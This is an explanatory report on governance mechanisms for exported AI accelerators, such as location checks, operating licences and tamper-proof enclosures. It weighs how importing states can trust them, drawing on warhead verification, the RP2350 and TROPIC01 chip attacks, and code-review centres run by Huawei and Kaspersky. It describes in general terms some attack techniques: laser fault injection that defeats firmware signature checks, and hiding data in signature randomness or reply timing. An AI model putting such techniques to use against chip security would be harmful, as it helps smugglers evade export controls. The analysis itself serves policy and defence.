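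The buyer writes the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. Software turns this into designs for two chips. An advanced foreign factory makes the fast one, called the prover, and the buyer's own factory makes the slow one, called the verifier. The prover takes an input x and returns a result y. The verifier then sends it a series of random challenges, working back one layer at a time from the result to the input. If y is wrong, the prover's responses will almost certainly be inconsistent, and the verifier rejects the result.

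If the calculation has d layers with w operations in each, doing it directly takes about dw steps. The prover needs about dw log w steps, and the verifier needs only about d log w, plus the time to read the input and the result. With 20 layers of about a million operations each, the direct calculation takes 21 million steps, while questioning the prover takes the verifier about 400. But if the input and the result each contain a million numbers, the verifier must also read two million numbers, so it does only about ten times less work than the direct calculation.

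The method makes sense if the two chips together use less area and energy than a trusted chip would need for the whole calculation. Walfish compared a trusted factory at 350 nanometres, the technology of 1997, with an untrusted one at 7 nanometres. By his rule of thumb, a circuit's area is proportional to the square of transistor size, and its energy use to the cube. A chip from the older factory would therefore need 2,500 times the area and 125,000 times the energy for the same work.

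Even with such a large gap, the savings were modest and appeared only in some cases. The team tested a mathematical transform used in signal processing and batches of elliptic-curve multiplications, using simulations and published chip data. To produce savings, a calculation had to be large, consist mostly of additions and multiplications, and have relatively few layers. The verifier also needed data prepared in advance, and the buyer had to spread the cost of preparing it over many chips. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), a later paper by some of the same researchers, points out that the original cost calculations left out this preparation.

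AI seems a promising use at first, because most of its computation is matrix multiplication, which is easy to check. A verifier can test whether AB = C by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results will very probably differ. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

Other parts of an AI model are harder to check. Accelerators round their results, so a correct answer may fail an exact test, while a looser test can let an implant make small changes undetected. Models also use functions that are hard to express as additions and multiplications. Researchers have made progress since 2016. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues presented zkLLM, which could prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had calculated one response correctly. Producing the proof took up to 15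 minutes, which may be acceptable for an occasional audit but not for every request to a busy service.

The most important limitation for an importer is that the proof covers only the result. An accelerator could give a correct answer and a valid proof but still copy the customer's data to a spy or stop on command. Verifiable chips therefore mainly help buyers who fear false results, which is not what importing states have complained about most.

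### Very old and simple parts

Arms inspectors have worked on a closely related problem for decades. They can check that an object is a real nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation and comparing the result with that of a warhead both sides have accepted as genuine. But a detailed measurement might reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, sealed devices that take the measurement and show only whether the object passed.

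In warhead verification, the host country fears that the inspection device will record or transmit secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to approve a fake. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that an information barrier moves the problem from the warhead to the device, because both sides must then rule out hidden functions in it. An exporter and an importer have the same conflict over a governance processor, since the exporter wants a true report and the importer wants the processor to reveal nothing else.

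Letting each side examine the device creates new opportunities for tampering. Under New START, a US–Russian treaty signed in 2010, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). The host could partly disassemble it for up to eight hours with an inspector present, and kept it in its own storage between visits. These checks could reassure the host but leave the inspectors worried that their equipment had been tampered with.

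Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, report that almost thirty years of research had not produced a widely accepted information barrier. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor also used in the Apple II home computer. It has only about 4,200 transistors and was made with 8-micrometre technology. Its designers did not know it would be used to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to add a backdoor for that purpose.

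A chip's age offers less protection against forgery. A state could disguise a modern chip as a 6502, or alter a genuine one, so both sides would still have to inspect it. Inspection is fairly easy because a 6502's circuits are large enough to see with an ordinary microscope. Caliptra has about 1,500 times as many transistors, and they are far too small to see this way.

An old processor such as the 6502 could do part of a location check. Its clock ticks only about once every microsecond, but that is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China. Signing a message would probably take it minutes, but it could sign after timing a landmark's reply. However, the result would show only where the 6502 was, so an owner could leave it in Malaysia and move the accelerator to Shenzhen unless a tamper-proof enclosure held the two together.

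The comparison with warheads fails for a processor that has to handle an accelerator's data. The 6502 can move at most about a megabyte a second, and an H100 can exchange data with neighbouring chips up to 900,000 times as fast. An information barrier also takes one reading at an agreed time, often with both sides watching, while a governance processor would run unattended for years.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* proposes recording only two particle counts instead of a full radiation spectrum, which leaves far less information to leak and removes the need for digital hardware. The designers of a governance mechanism could apply part of this lesson by first deciding how little the exporter needs to know, then building the simplest device that can report it.

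### Keeping the chips off outside networks

Isolation protects an importer by cutting off an implant's communications while leaving the implant in place. The data centre puts its accelerators on a closed network. All traffic in or out passes through a gateway, a computer that the importer has built or chosen, perhaps with a domestic RISC-V processor. The gateway lets through only approved kinds of message.

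Isolating the accelerator behind a gateway makes it hard for a spy to send a trigger to an implant or receive data from it. The gateway can also encrypt outgoing traffic again with the importer's own keys, which would protect it even if the accelerator's random numbers were predictable. Isolation can't prevent a timed shutdown. It is also less useful for a public AI service, because a spy could pose as a customer, trigger the implant with an unusual request and find the stolen data in the answer.

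A limit on outgoing data reduces this risk. Scher and Thiergart discuss such limits for a different purpose, to show that a data centre isn't taking part in a large training run. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only enough outside bandwidth to deliver text. If the group produced 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, it would need about 400 kilobytes a second. Copying a terabyte of model weights at that rate would take 29 days. An exporter and an importer could both want this limit, but it wouldn't protect small secrets such as a 32-byte encryption key, which could be sent in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

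Isolating the network conflicts with chip governance because it also blocks location pings and requests for new operating licences. Inspectors could instead visit the site, count the chips and install cameras, a method Scher and Thiergart think states could use immediately. The owner would then have to let foreign officials into the building.

The alternative is to make the permitted message so short and predictable that the gateway can check every byte. For a location check, it might contain 96 bytes:

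- 16 bytes for the chip's registered number
- 32 bytes that repeat the random challenge from the landmark server
- 48 bytes for a signature on both

The gateway already has the number and the challenge, so it would detect if the chip changed either. The signature is harder to check for hidden data because it looks random. With ECDSA, a common method, the chip picks a new random value for every signature. Many different signatures are valid for the same message, so an implant could hide data in the choice. Other methods, such as BLS signatures, allow only one valid signature for each key and message, so an implant can't hide data in a signature that the gateway has verified.

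An implant could still send information by varying how quickly it answers. To prevent this, the gateway could release every reply exactly 2 milliseconds after the challenge arrived, assuming the chip could sign that fast. In optical fibre, the delay would make the chip look up to 200 kilometres farther away. Under a 5-millisecond limit, the data centre would have to be within about 300 kilometres of the landmark instead of 500. The delay wouldn't weaken the exporter's location check, because it can't make a chip look nearer. The implant could then leak information only by failing to answer. At one bit per daily check, sending a 256-bit key would take more than eight months, and the owner would probably notice the failures.

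The gateway could require requests for an operating licence to be predictable, like those Petrie sketches for his off-switch. Predictable requests would protect the importer's secrets, but the chip would still stop if the exporter refused to renew the licence.

Such a location message also does not show how the owner uses the chips. If an agreement limited large training runs, the exporter would want to check the jobs the chips run. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which the owner records every job and a verifier reruns some of them in a mutually trusted data centre, which all sides trust not to leak the code or data. Harack and colleagues propose combining such a site with dedicated verification hardware in ordinary data centres. If the verifier reran a random 1 per cent of jobs, an owner who falsified 300 entries would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught.

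This would let an exporter check an importer's work without receiving its models, and the importer would not need to let a foreign processor report on them. But the trusted site would hold everyone's secrets in one place, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". Its chips might contain implants, so the states would have to inspect them, guard the building and release little more than whether each job passed. They could focus that effort on one site instead of every data centre covered by the agreement.

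## What openness costs in security

Most of the safeguards discussed so far protect the importing state from the chip. The exporting state, however, needs the governance mechanism to keep working in a data centre it doesn't control. If a vendor publishes the design of its location check to reassure the Malaysian government, a smuggler in Kuala Lumpur can study the same files to learn how to defeat it.

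An exported governance mechanism has to reassure the importing state and also resist it, a conflict few other security products face. That state, or a company on its territory, holds the chip for years and can practise attacks on spare copies. By contrast, the buyer and maker of a safe both want it to resist burglars. A bank distrusts the people who carry its payment cards, but it doesn't have to convince them that the chip is harmless.

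### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that a system must stay secure even if it falls into enemy hands, which in modern terms means that the enemy may know everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but replacing a compromised cipher machine at every post takes far longer.

Anyone who wants to attack a chip on open sale can buy one. The Dutch chipmaker NXP kept the cipher in its Mifare Classic chip secret, and customers used more than a billion of these chips in transport tickets and door passes. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had worked out most of the cipher, partly by photographing the chip's layers. Researchers at Radboud University then found ways to copy the cards, and a Dutch court refused to stop them from publishing. The cipher had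 been weak since 1994, and secrecy only delayed the discovery until the cards were widely used.

The principle works well for cryptography and for most digital logic, where publishing a sound design barely weakens its security. Anyone can read the algorithm that signs a location message, but forging the signature still requires the chip's private key. If a reader finds a mistake in the logic, the designers can correct it before manufacture.

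Physical defences usually have no equivalent of a cryptographic key, which can stay secret when the design is published. An attacker who knows where a light sensor sits, how much light triggers it, and what path the enclosure's mesh follows knows where to cut. Designers also can't prove that an enclosure will resist attack once its drawings are public, so the weeks an attacker would otherwise spend searching for a sensor may be part of the protection.

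Engineers can narrow this gap by making each enclosure slightly different. In 2018 Vincent Immler and colleagues described a cover containing a grid of electrodes whose electrical properties vary by chance in manufacturing. The device measures the grid and derives a secret key from it. Drilling through the cover changes the measurements, so the key is lost. Publishing the design reveals how the cover works but not the measurements of any particular cover. Such a cover must still withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

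### How evaluators price a secret

European smart-card certification assigns a numerical value to secrecy. The rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's web page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) lists the versions and dates the applicable one to December 2025.

Evaluators attack the chip, then add up points for the time, expertise, equipment, number of samples and design knowledge that the attack required. A higher total means a harder attack and so a better result for the chip. They score the attack twice, once for devising it and once for repeating it on another copy, on the assumption that a second attacker has the first one's instructions. Design knowledge earns the following points:

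| Level of secrecy | Who has the information | Points for devising the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted | The developer, and other organisations under a confidentiality agreement | 2 | 2 |
| Sensitive | Particular teams at the developer, and outsiders only under a specific contract | 4 | 3 |
| Critical | Teams with a strict need to know | 6 | 5 |
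| Critical+ | A few individuals | 9 | Not practical |

Suppose an expert devises an attack in three weeks with specialised equipment, and another expert can repeat it in a few hours with the same equipment. For devising the attack, the chip gets 3 points for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment. For repeating it, the chip gets 3, 4 and 4, which brings the total to 22. The score stays at 22 if the design is public, but rises to 28 if the first attacker needed critical information. Repeating the attack rarely adds points for secrecy, because the instructions normally include whatever the first attacker learned.

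Six points is a lot on this scale, where needing an expert rather than a layman to devise an attack adds only five. A vendor that publishes its design therefore has to make up those points with stronger defences, which is why Huang regards certification as an obstacle to open chips.

The points assume that the secret is hard to get. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) covers products closer to flexHEG's enclosure, and it has evaluators explain why an attacker could not replace critical design information with more time and expertise. That would be hard to show if the attacker is a state that can take the device apart and work out the design. These rules also have no critical level, and they give sensitive information only 3 points for devising an attack and 4 for repeating it.

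Neither table gives a vendor credit for fixing flaws that outside readers found. The tables measure how openness harms security much better than how it helps, so evidence of the benefit has to come from chips that outsiders have attacked.

### The RP2350 challenge

The British company Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a small processor that costs about a dollar, in August 2024. The chip is only partly open. Raspberry Pi publishes the startup code and one of the chip's two processor designs. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* explains that the company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret stored in the chip because it hoped to find weaknesses before customers relied on the chip.

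Nobody had succeeded by early September, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. In January 2025 it announced four winners and paid each the full $20,000. Hextree, a security firm it had hired, found a fifth weakness. All the attacks required physical access to the chip. Most disturbed it at a critical moment so that a security check failed, and one read stored data with an ion beam.

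Raspberry Pi learned that it had overestimated how well the chip's sensors detected tampering and how much a laser attack would cost. Owners could protect existing chips against some of the attacks by changing settings or storing secrets differently, but two attacks had no remedy at the time.

One of those two was already public. According to Tom's Hardware's *It looks like the Raspberry Pi RP2350 Hacking Challenge has been beaten*, the engineer Aedan Cullen had presented his attack at a hacker conference in late December and released supporting material online. A corrected chip reached the market about seven months later.

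Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* reports that the new version fixed four of the five weaknesses. The fifth was in the memory, and the company promised advice on storing secrets more safely. It stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold chips, but by then it had sold more than half a million boards. The fixes were changes to the chip's wiring, so owners of older chips can't install them. The company also planned to use about 30,000 chips of an intermediate version, which had only some of the fixes, in its own boards.

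Raspberry Pi's chief executive, Eben Upton, agreed when a reader objected that this strategy publicised attacks. He added that the best strategy might change as more vulnerable devices came into use. A public challenge is most valuable before mass sales, when the vendor can still fix the design and few people own the flawed chip.

### The TROPIC01 review

TROPIC01, a chip built to protect keys (a secure element), is a better test of openness because its maker, Tropic Square of Prague, publishes most of the chip's logic and firmware. Its uses include Trezor's Safe 7, a cryptocurrency hardware wallet. Tropic Square gave samples to the Donjon, the security laboratory of Trezor's French competitor Ledger.

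Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes how a laser made the chip accept firmware that Tropic Square had not signed. The laboratory started work on 23 December 2025 and first broke in on 26 January 2026. The researchers used the published code to work out which stage of the signature check to attack.

Tropic Square had kept the design of its laser detectors confidential, but the attack still worked without setting them off. However, the company had given the researchers samples whose detectors they could switch off while they practised. An outsider might not get such samples, and under the smart-card rules, an attack that depends on them scores extra points for difficulty.

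A further month of attempts failed to break into the chip's best-protected storage. Tropic Square's engineers, who knew the whole architecture, then found a way in. They told the Donjon laboratory that a weakness existed but not what it was, and the laboratory later found its own way in. Even a brief warning can help an attacker, because it confirms that the search is worth continuing.

The fixes were slow and incomplete. In April the company sent samples with a changed setting that owners of existing chips could also use. This made the attack harder, but the Donjon could still carry it out consistently in under an hour. Tropic Square's *Potential Bypass of Firmware Verification by Laser Fault Injection* (2026) acknowledges that every production chip in the field is affected. The company expected to have corrected chips in late 2026, almost a year after the first report.

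Trezor (2026) confirmed that it could not remotely fix the chips in its customers' devices. It said customers' money was safe because the chip was only one of three separate layers of protection. A governance mechanism that relied on a single chip would have no other layers of protection.

A closed design might not have done better. The Block's *Ledger researchers disclose Tangem card flaw* reports that the same laboratory used a laser to reset the password on Tangem's cryptocurrency cards. The cards contain a chip with a high security certificate, but the flaw was in Tangem's own firmware, which isn't public. It affects every card in circulation, and Tangem can't patch it. The company calls the risk to everyday users "virtually non-existent". This case shows that secret code can still have a permanent flaw, though one case isn't enough to tell whether closed chips have as many flaws as open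 ones.

### Who learns most from publication

Aarne and Petrie reject secrecy as a way to improve physical security because the main attackers in their scheme are the participating states, which would presumably know how the oversight system works anyway. Publishing its design would therefore mainly allow independent scrutiny.

This argument is about oversight of production, such as the rules for cameras, inspectors and random sampling. It is convincing for a treaty whose members run the system together. States that had jointly designed an enclosure would also know its weak points. But under US export controls, Malaysia would know only what the US government or the vendor told it, and a smuggler would know even less.

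A state with a good laboratory can recover much of a secret design by taking devices apart, so publication saves it some time. Smugglers without a laboratory gain more, because they are more likely to lack expertise than equipment, and published instructions for an attack can replace much of that expertise. They can probably afford the equipment. Tropic Square put the cost of the laser set-up at more than €30,000, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* claims that smugglers brought over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025.

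A defence that is very hard to break the first time but easy to break again would do little against large-scale smuggling. If repeating the attack took an hour per accelerator, defeating the location checks on 10,000 smuggled accelerators would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people. At $30,000 each, the accelerators would be worth $300 million.

Even with a chip's published design, an attacker still needs the expertise to find a flaw. Defenders can use the same files. For example, French and Austrian researchers used OpenTitan's circuit description to analyse its resistance to deliberate faults, according to CEA-List's *Analyzing robustness of secure systems against fault injection attacks in processor microarchitecture*. The exporter is in most danger when someone publishes working instructions for exploiting a flaw that cannot be fixed in chips already sold.

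The exporter would then need another way to check those chips. Aarne and Petrie propose random inspections for signs of tampering. Devices could also log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain any gaps. These checks would still work after the enclosure's design became public, but they would require the importing state to admit inspectors.

An importing state would also be harmed if someone broke the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie point out that evading limits on AI development would require compromising many devices, while stealing a powerful model might require compromising only one. If a Malaysian company kept its model inside these enclosures, a published attack would help thieves as well as smugglers. So the importer has its own reason to want some details kept from the public, provided its experts can see them.

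Openness also exposes trade secrets, a separate problem that mainly affects the vendor. It affects the exporting state too, because publishing an accelerator's full design would give foreign competitors some of the technology that export controls are meant to withhold. Publishing only the design of a small governance processor would avoid most of this exposure.

### Whether any mandate creates a vulnerability

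Part of the chip industry objects to any such mechanism, open or secret. Nvidia calls a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group, extends the objection to location checks. Vendors would sell the same chips at home and to allies, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might use it to locate chips in American military systems or disable them. Older chips could keep the flaw even after the rules improved.

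The Center was writing about the original Chip Security Act. The sponsors have since made the bill less intrusive, and the current text exempts chips inside the United States. However, a vendor might still find it cheaper to build one version for everyone.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, stresses that the bill requires no particular technology and lets owners of disconnected data centres choose on-site audits. Companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. The Fund adds that signal-timing checks rely on security features that advanced chips already have.

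This is a good answer to the claim that any mandate creates a vulnerability, since an audit adds no code to the chip. It is less complete for a location check, because even a check built on existing features needs software that responds to an outside server, and that software may contain mistakes. Nvidia's objection is strong for an operating licence. An attacker who kept the licence server offline long enough could stop every chip that depended on it, even if the code had no flaws. Openness can help reviewers find mistakes in a location check, but it can't remove the licence's weakness, because stopping chips is what the licence is for.

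### Degrees of openness

A vendor doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Four arrangements would answer different parts of the importer's four questions:

| Arrangement | What does the mechanism do? | Is the published code running? | Does the silicon match the design? | Who can change the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Answered for the current version | Unanswered without a rebuilt binary and trustworthy attestation | Unanswered without physical inspection | Unanswered |
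| Review under confidentiality | Answered for the reviewers only | Unanswered unless they can match the code to the chips | Unanswered unless they also get the layout and sample chips | Unanswered |
| Open logic with confidential physical defences | Answered except for the closed parts | Unanswered if the startup code is closed | Unanswered for the closed parts | Unanswered |
| Delayed release | Unanswered until release | Unanswered until release, then as for full publication | Unanswered until release, then as for full publication | Unanswered |

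The last column is the same for every arrangement because the answer depends on keys, contracts and law more than on the design.

**Full publication** gives an importer the most evidence, and smaller states benefit most because they can use other people's reviews. It also gives smugglers the most help with physical attacks. It suits the signing code and the format of the location message, where secrecy adds little protection.

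Confidential review lets the importing state's experts examine the design while keeping it from smugglers, though everyone else has to trust a report they can't check. If the importing state is the likely attacker, the review reveals the design to the party the vendor most wanted to keep out.

**Open logic with confidential physical defences** is close to what Tropic Square does. It keeps secret the details that benefit most from secrecy, but the closed parts may matter to the importer. In flexHEG, for instance, a buyer would want to know that no outside signal could trigger the circuit that destroys the chip. The vendor could publish every connection to that circuit while keeping the sensors' positions and sensitivity confidential. The closed area can easily grow too large, as in TROPIC01, where the main processor's startup code is closed as well as the laser detectors.

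**Delayed release** can apply to a whole design or only to its flaws. If a vendor delays the whole design, the importer has to buy the chips before it can study the design. Delaying the details of a flaw is easier to justify. Tropic Square warned its business partners about a flaw in its TROPIC01 chip before telling the public in June 2026, and it is withholding the full technical details until spring 2027, after the corrected chips are due. The company's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) says the delay is meant to reduce the risk of misuse.

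Vendors normally warn customers early about security flaws because customers want them fixed. But a customer subject to a governance mechanism might prefer to exploit a flaw in it. Warning Malaysia early may tip off a potential attacker, while waiting may leave Malaysian data exposed without the owner's knowledge. The vendor could reduce the problem by warning immediately about any flaw that endangers the owner's data and delaying warnings about flaws that only help someone evade the location check. Some flaws would do both, and the importer should insist on being told about those, since its secrets are at risk.

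An exporter and an importer could reasonably agree to publish the logic and startup code, show the physical defences to the importer's experts under confidentiality, and hold a public challenge to break the chip's security before mass production. The exporter would have to accept that some of those experts might help an attacker. It could limit the harm by designing the enclosure on the assumption that its drawings will leak, and by relying on the secrecy of the sensors only to delay an attacker.

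## How governments have responded to code review and inspection

An importing state might still refuse a chip whose vendor had opened its design on sensible terms. No vendor or exporting state is known to have offered an openly designed governance mechanism on an exported AI chip, so there is no direct evidence of how an importing state would respond. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence comes closest, because customers can read the source code of its agent, but the agent relies on closed firmware. The best available evidence comes from governments that have reviewed, or demanded to review, other foreign technology.

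### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

The fullest public record concerns Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government, which had been managing the risks of Huawei's equipment for about six years. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say over which products they examined.

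The staff could read Huawei's source code inside the building and test its equipment in copies of British operators' networks. They normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but in 2019 they delayed giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw. The public saw only an annual report from an Oversight Board, which the head of the NCSC chaired with a Huawei executive as deputy. Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

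The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), its next report (HCSEC Oversight Board (2020)) and its *Annual Report 2021* (2021) give an idea of how much a centre of this size could do:

| Year of the work | Staff at year end | Products evaluated | Operators' networks evaluated | Matching source code to binaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 3 | Four trial products, checks unfinished |
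| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 4 | Eight builds verified |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | 5 | Eight builds met the NCSC's requirement |

The centre first tried in 2011 to show that the source code it was reading produced the binaries in British networks. The attempt failed because Huawei's headquarters had sent only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017.

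The centre then found that it could not easily recreate many of Huawei's build environments. Some of the build tools gave different results each time, and the virtual machines used for building contained leftovers from earlier work. The centre asked only for an equivalent file, which is a looser test than a reproducible build. One piece of broadband equipment passed, but no British operator could install the version that passed because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

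In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board warned that nobody could yet be confident that the reviewed code was the code in use. Later that year, eight years after the first attempt, eight builds were verified to match the reviewed code. However, the Board called the work a "bespoke project" for Britain, separate from Huawei's normal build process, and the NCSC doubted that it would last.

In 2018 the reviewers reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems in the code to operators. One release of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. A later release had only six copies, but it still included code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. Huawei had rules against certain unsafe ways of copying memory, yet in some of the code an unsafe function had the name of a safe one. The HCSEC Oversight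 Board suggested that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment that could be reached from ordinary users' connections. Huawei fixed them on time, but the fix added a command that switched off other protections. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four operators, so the centre had to analyse each version separately. An importer of AI chips could avoid much of that work by insisting that the vendor ship the same firmware to every customer.

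The HCSEC Oversight Board's confidence fell as the centre learned more. The Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) told the government that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated". Its report on 2017–18 offered "only limited assurance" of this, and the next two reports kept that wording. In 2019 the Board explained that it could give even limited assurance only because the centre understood the defects fairly well. In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, but the Board still saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

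The NCSC attributed the 2019 rise in reported flaws in Huawei's code to better work by the centre and to a few badly written components, which means the code had not necessarily got worse. Huawei was also the only vendor with its own NCSC security programme of this kind, so the reports cannot show whether its competitors' code was any better. A vendor that opens its code may therefore look worse than one that keeps it closed.

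Huawei drew a different conclusion from the 2019 report, claiming that it confirmed the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). In the report, the NCSC said only that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects it had identified. That is reassuring about the flaws the centre found, but it leaves open whether there were others. A deliberate flaw would also be hard to recognise among hundreds of accidental ones.

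The British government kept Huawei in its networks for years on these terms. In January 2020 it let the company help build 5G networks but barred it from the most sensitive "core" and capped its market share at 35 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That July, after new US sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, the government banned purchases of the company's 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027, according to its announcement *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*.

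The sanctions also threatened the review itself. The NCSC said the sanctions could stop Huawei from sending products, designs and binaries to Banbury, because the centre belonged to a sanctioned company. Huawei and the NCSC solved that problem in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company. But they could not remove the risk that Huawei would have to redesign its products around different chips or build them with new, untested tools. The NCSC thought it would be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in such equipment.

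A Malaysian centre for reviewing American AI chips would have a similar weakness. The US government could stop the vendor from sending it designs or firmware, just as it could stop exports of the chips. Before paying for the hardware, the importing state should therefore want a copy of everything its reviewers need.

Access probably influenced British policy, though less than Huawei might have hoped. Operators were using Huawei's equipment before the centre opened, so Huawei did not owe its first sales to the review. The review did give ministers a reason to keep buying despite known defects, and the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Britain's confidence encouraged other European governments to look for a compromise. This influence depends partly on publishing the centre's annual reports, which have not appeared since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency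 relating to Huawei*, which relays an article in The Telegraph.

### Kaspersky and the law its maker answers to

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, offered to open its code after losing the US government's trust. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security banned federal agencies from using its products because of alleged ties to Russian intelligence. That October the company promised an independent review of its source code and three transparency centres, including one in the United States, according to Fortune (2017).

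Government experts and business customers can visit Kaspersky's centres to examine source code, software updates and the rules the software uses to detect threats. The company now lists 13 locations, including Kuala Lumpur, Riyadh and São Paulo. It first offered only the source code of its main products, and in July 2023 it added everything that corporate customers run on their own computers. Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative* counts 34 visits in 2022–2023, an average of fewer than four for each of the nine centres listed in February 2023. The count does not show what the visitors found.

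One of those nine centres was in Woburn, Massachusetts, so American officials could read the code in their own country. The Commerce Department still banned Kaspersky's software in June 2024. The company had to stop new sales in the United States from 20 July and updates for existing customers from 29 September.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives three grounds for the ban:

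1. Kaspersky is subject to Russian jurisdiction and must comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. The company did not dispute either point.
2. Its software has full access to the computers it protects, so Russia could use it to collect sensitive data.
3. Kaspersky could install malicious software or withhold the updates that protect particular customers.

The second and third describe powers that any antivirus company has. The first made them grounds for a ban, because Russia could order Kaspersky to use them. American intelligence officials had taken the same view of Russian law in CTIIC's *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users’ Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (2023), though they also alleged close ties between the company and Russian intelligence.

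In the public part of its determination, the department did not claim that anyone had found a backdoor in Kaspersky's code. It rejected the company's offer to change its American staff and operations, because employees in Russia would still have had technical access. It also rejected Kaspersky's data-protection policies as a safeguard, because the company's leaders could change them at will.

Code review can help buyers find out what a product contains, but it does not show what a foreign government might order the maker to do next year. Buyers who distrust the law that governs the maker therefore need a different remedy from those who distrust the product. Kaspersky, for example, would have had the same obligations to the FSB even if it had published all of its code.

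An importing state could use much of this reasoning against American chips, since Nvidia is subject to American law and can change its firmware or withhold an update after a review. The United States has refused, as a buyer, to accept access to code as enough protection against a foreign government's power over a vendor, so it would be in a weak position to tell Malaysia that such access should be enough.

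But the comparison is not exact. Antivirus software needs frequent updates to detect new threats, and the department noted that Kaspersky could change some of its detection rules daily. A buyer who refused all updates would soon have little protection. A location check needs far fewer changes, so an importer could keep a reviewed version, require its own signature on any new version, and put the chips behind a gateway it controlled. These measures would not change American law, but they would leave a vendor with fewer ways to carry out orders from Washington after the sale.

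### Microsoft's Government Security Program

Microsoft launched its Government Security Program in January 2003, partly because governments were interested in open-source alternatives to Windows. The programme lets approved governments read Windows source code free of charge, under confidentiality terms. Russia and NATO were among the first to join, and China followed within weeks. Microsoft later opened transparency centres in the United States, Belgium, Singapore, Brazil and China, where officials can analyse the code but cannot take it away. Microsoft says more than 45 countries and international organisations take part.

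Participants in Microsoft's programme have published very little about what they found, so there is no record comparable to the Huawei Oversight Board's. Most have kept buying Windows, as Microsoft wanted, but this is weak evidence that access persuaded them to. They already used Windows, had staff trained on it and ran programs that needed it, and governments outside the programme kept buying it too.

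Windows also sold well in countries with reason to distrust American law. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden listed Microsoft among the companies whose customers' data the NSA collected through its PRISM programme. Most governments kept using Windows, probably because replacing it would have been expensive and disruptive. An American customer could replace Kaspersky with another antivirus program in an afternoon. The difficulty of switching may explain more of the difference between the two cases than anything reviewers saw in the code.

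China shows that access to code may matter little once a government wants to replace the software. In May 2014, eleven years after China joined the programme, its central procurement office excluded Windows 8 from new government computers. Microsoft then worked with a state-owned Chinese company on an edition of Windows 10, announced in 2017, that gave the government more control over updates and let it use its own encryption. These concessions went well beyond letting officials read the code, yet China continued to develop and favour domestic operating systems.

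### India's cameras and China's approved processors

India has made testing a condition of sale for internet-connected surveillance cameras, whereas Huawei, Kaspersky and Microsoft each decided what to offer for inspection. India announced the rules in April 2024 and began enforcing them a year later. Reuters reported in May 2025 that manufacturers must submit hardware, software and source code for assessment in government laboratories. Industry executives told Reuters that companies run their own tests on the source code and send in the results, and that a laboratory can demand the code itself if a camera uses a proprietary communication protocol. Indian officials may also inspect factories abroad.

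India's main worry was spying through Chinese cameras. In 2021 a minister had told parliament that government institutions were using a million cameras from Chinese companies. But the rules don't name any country, so on paper a manufacturer from anywhere can sell its cameras in India if it lets the state inspect them and they pass.

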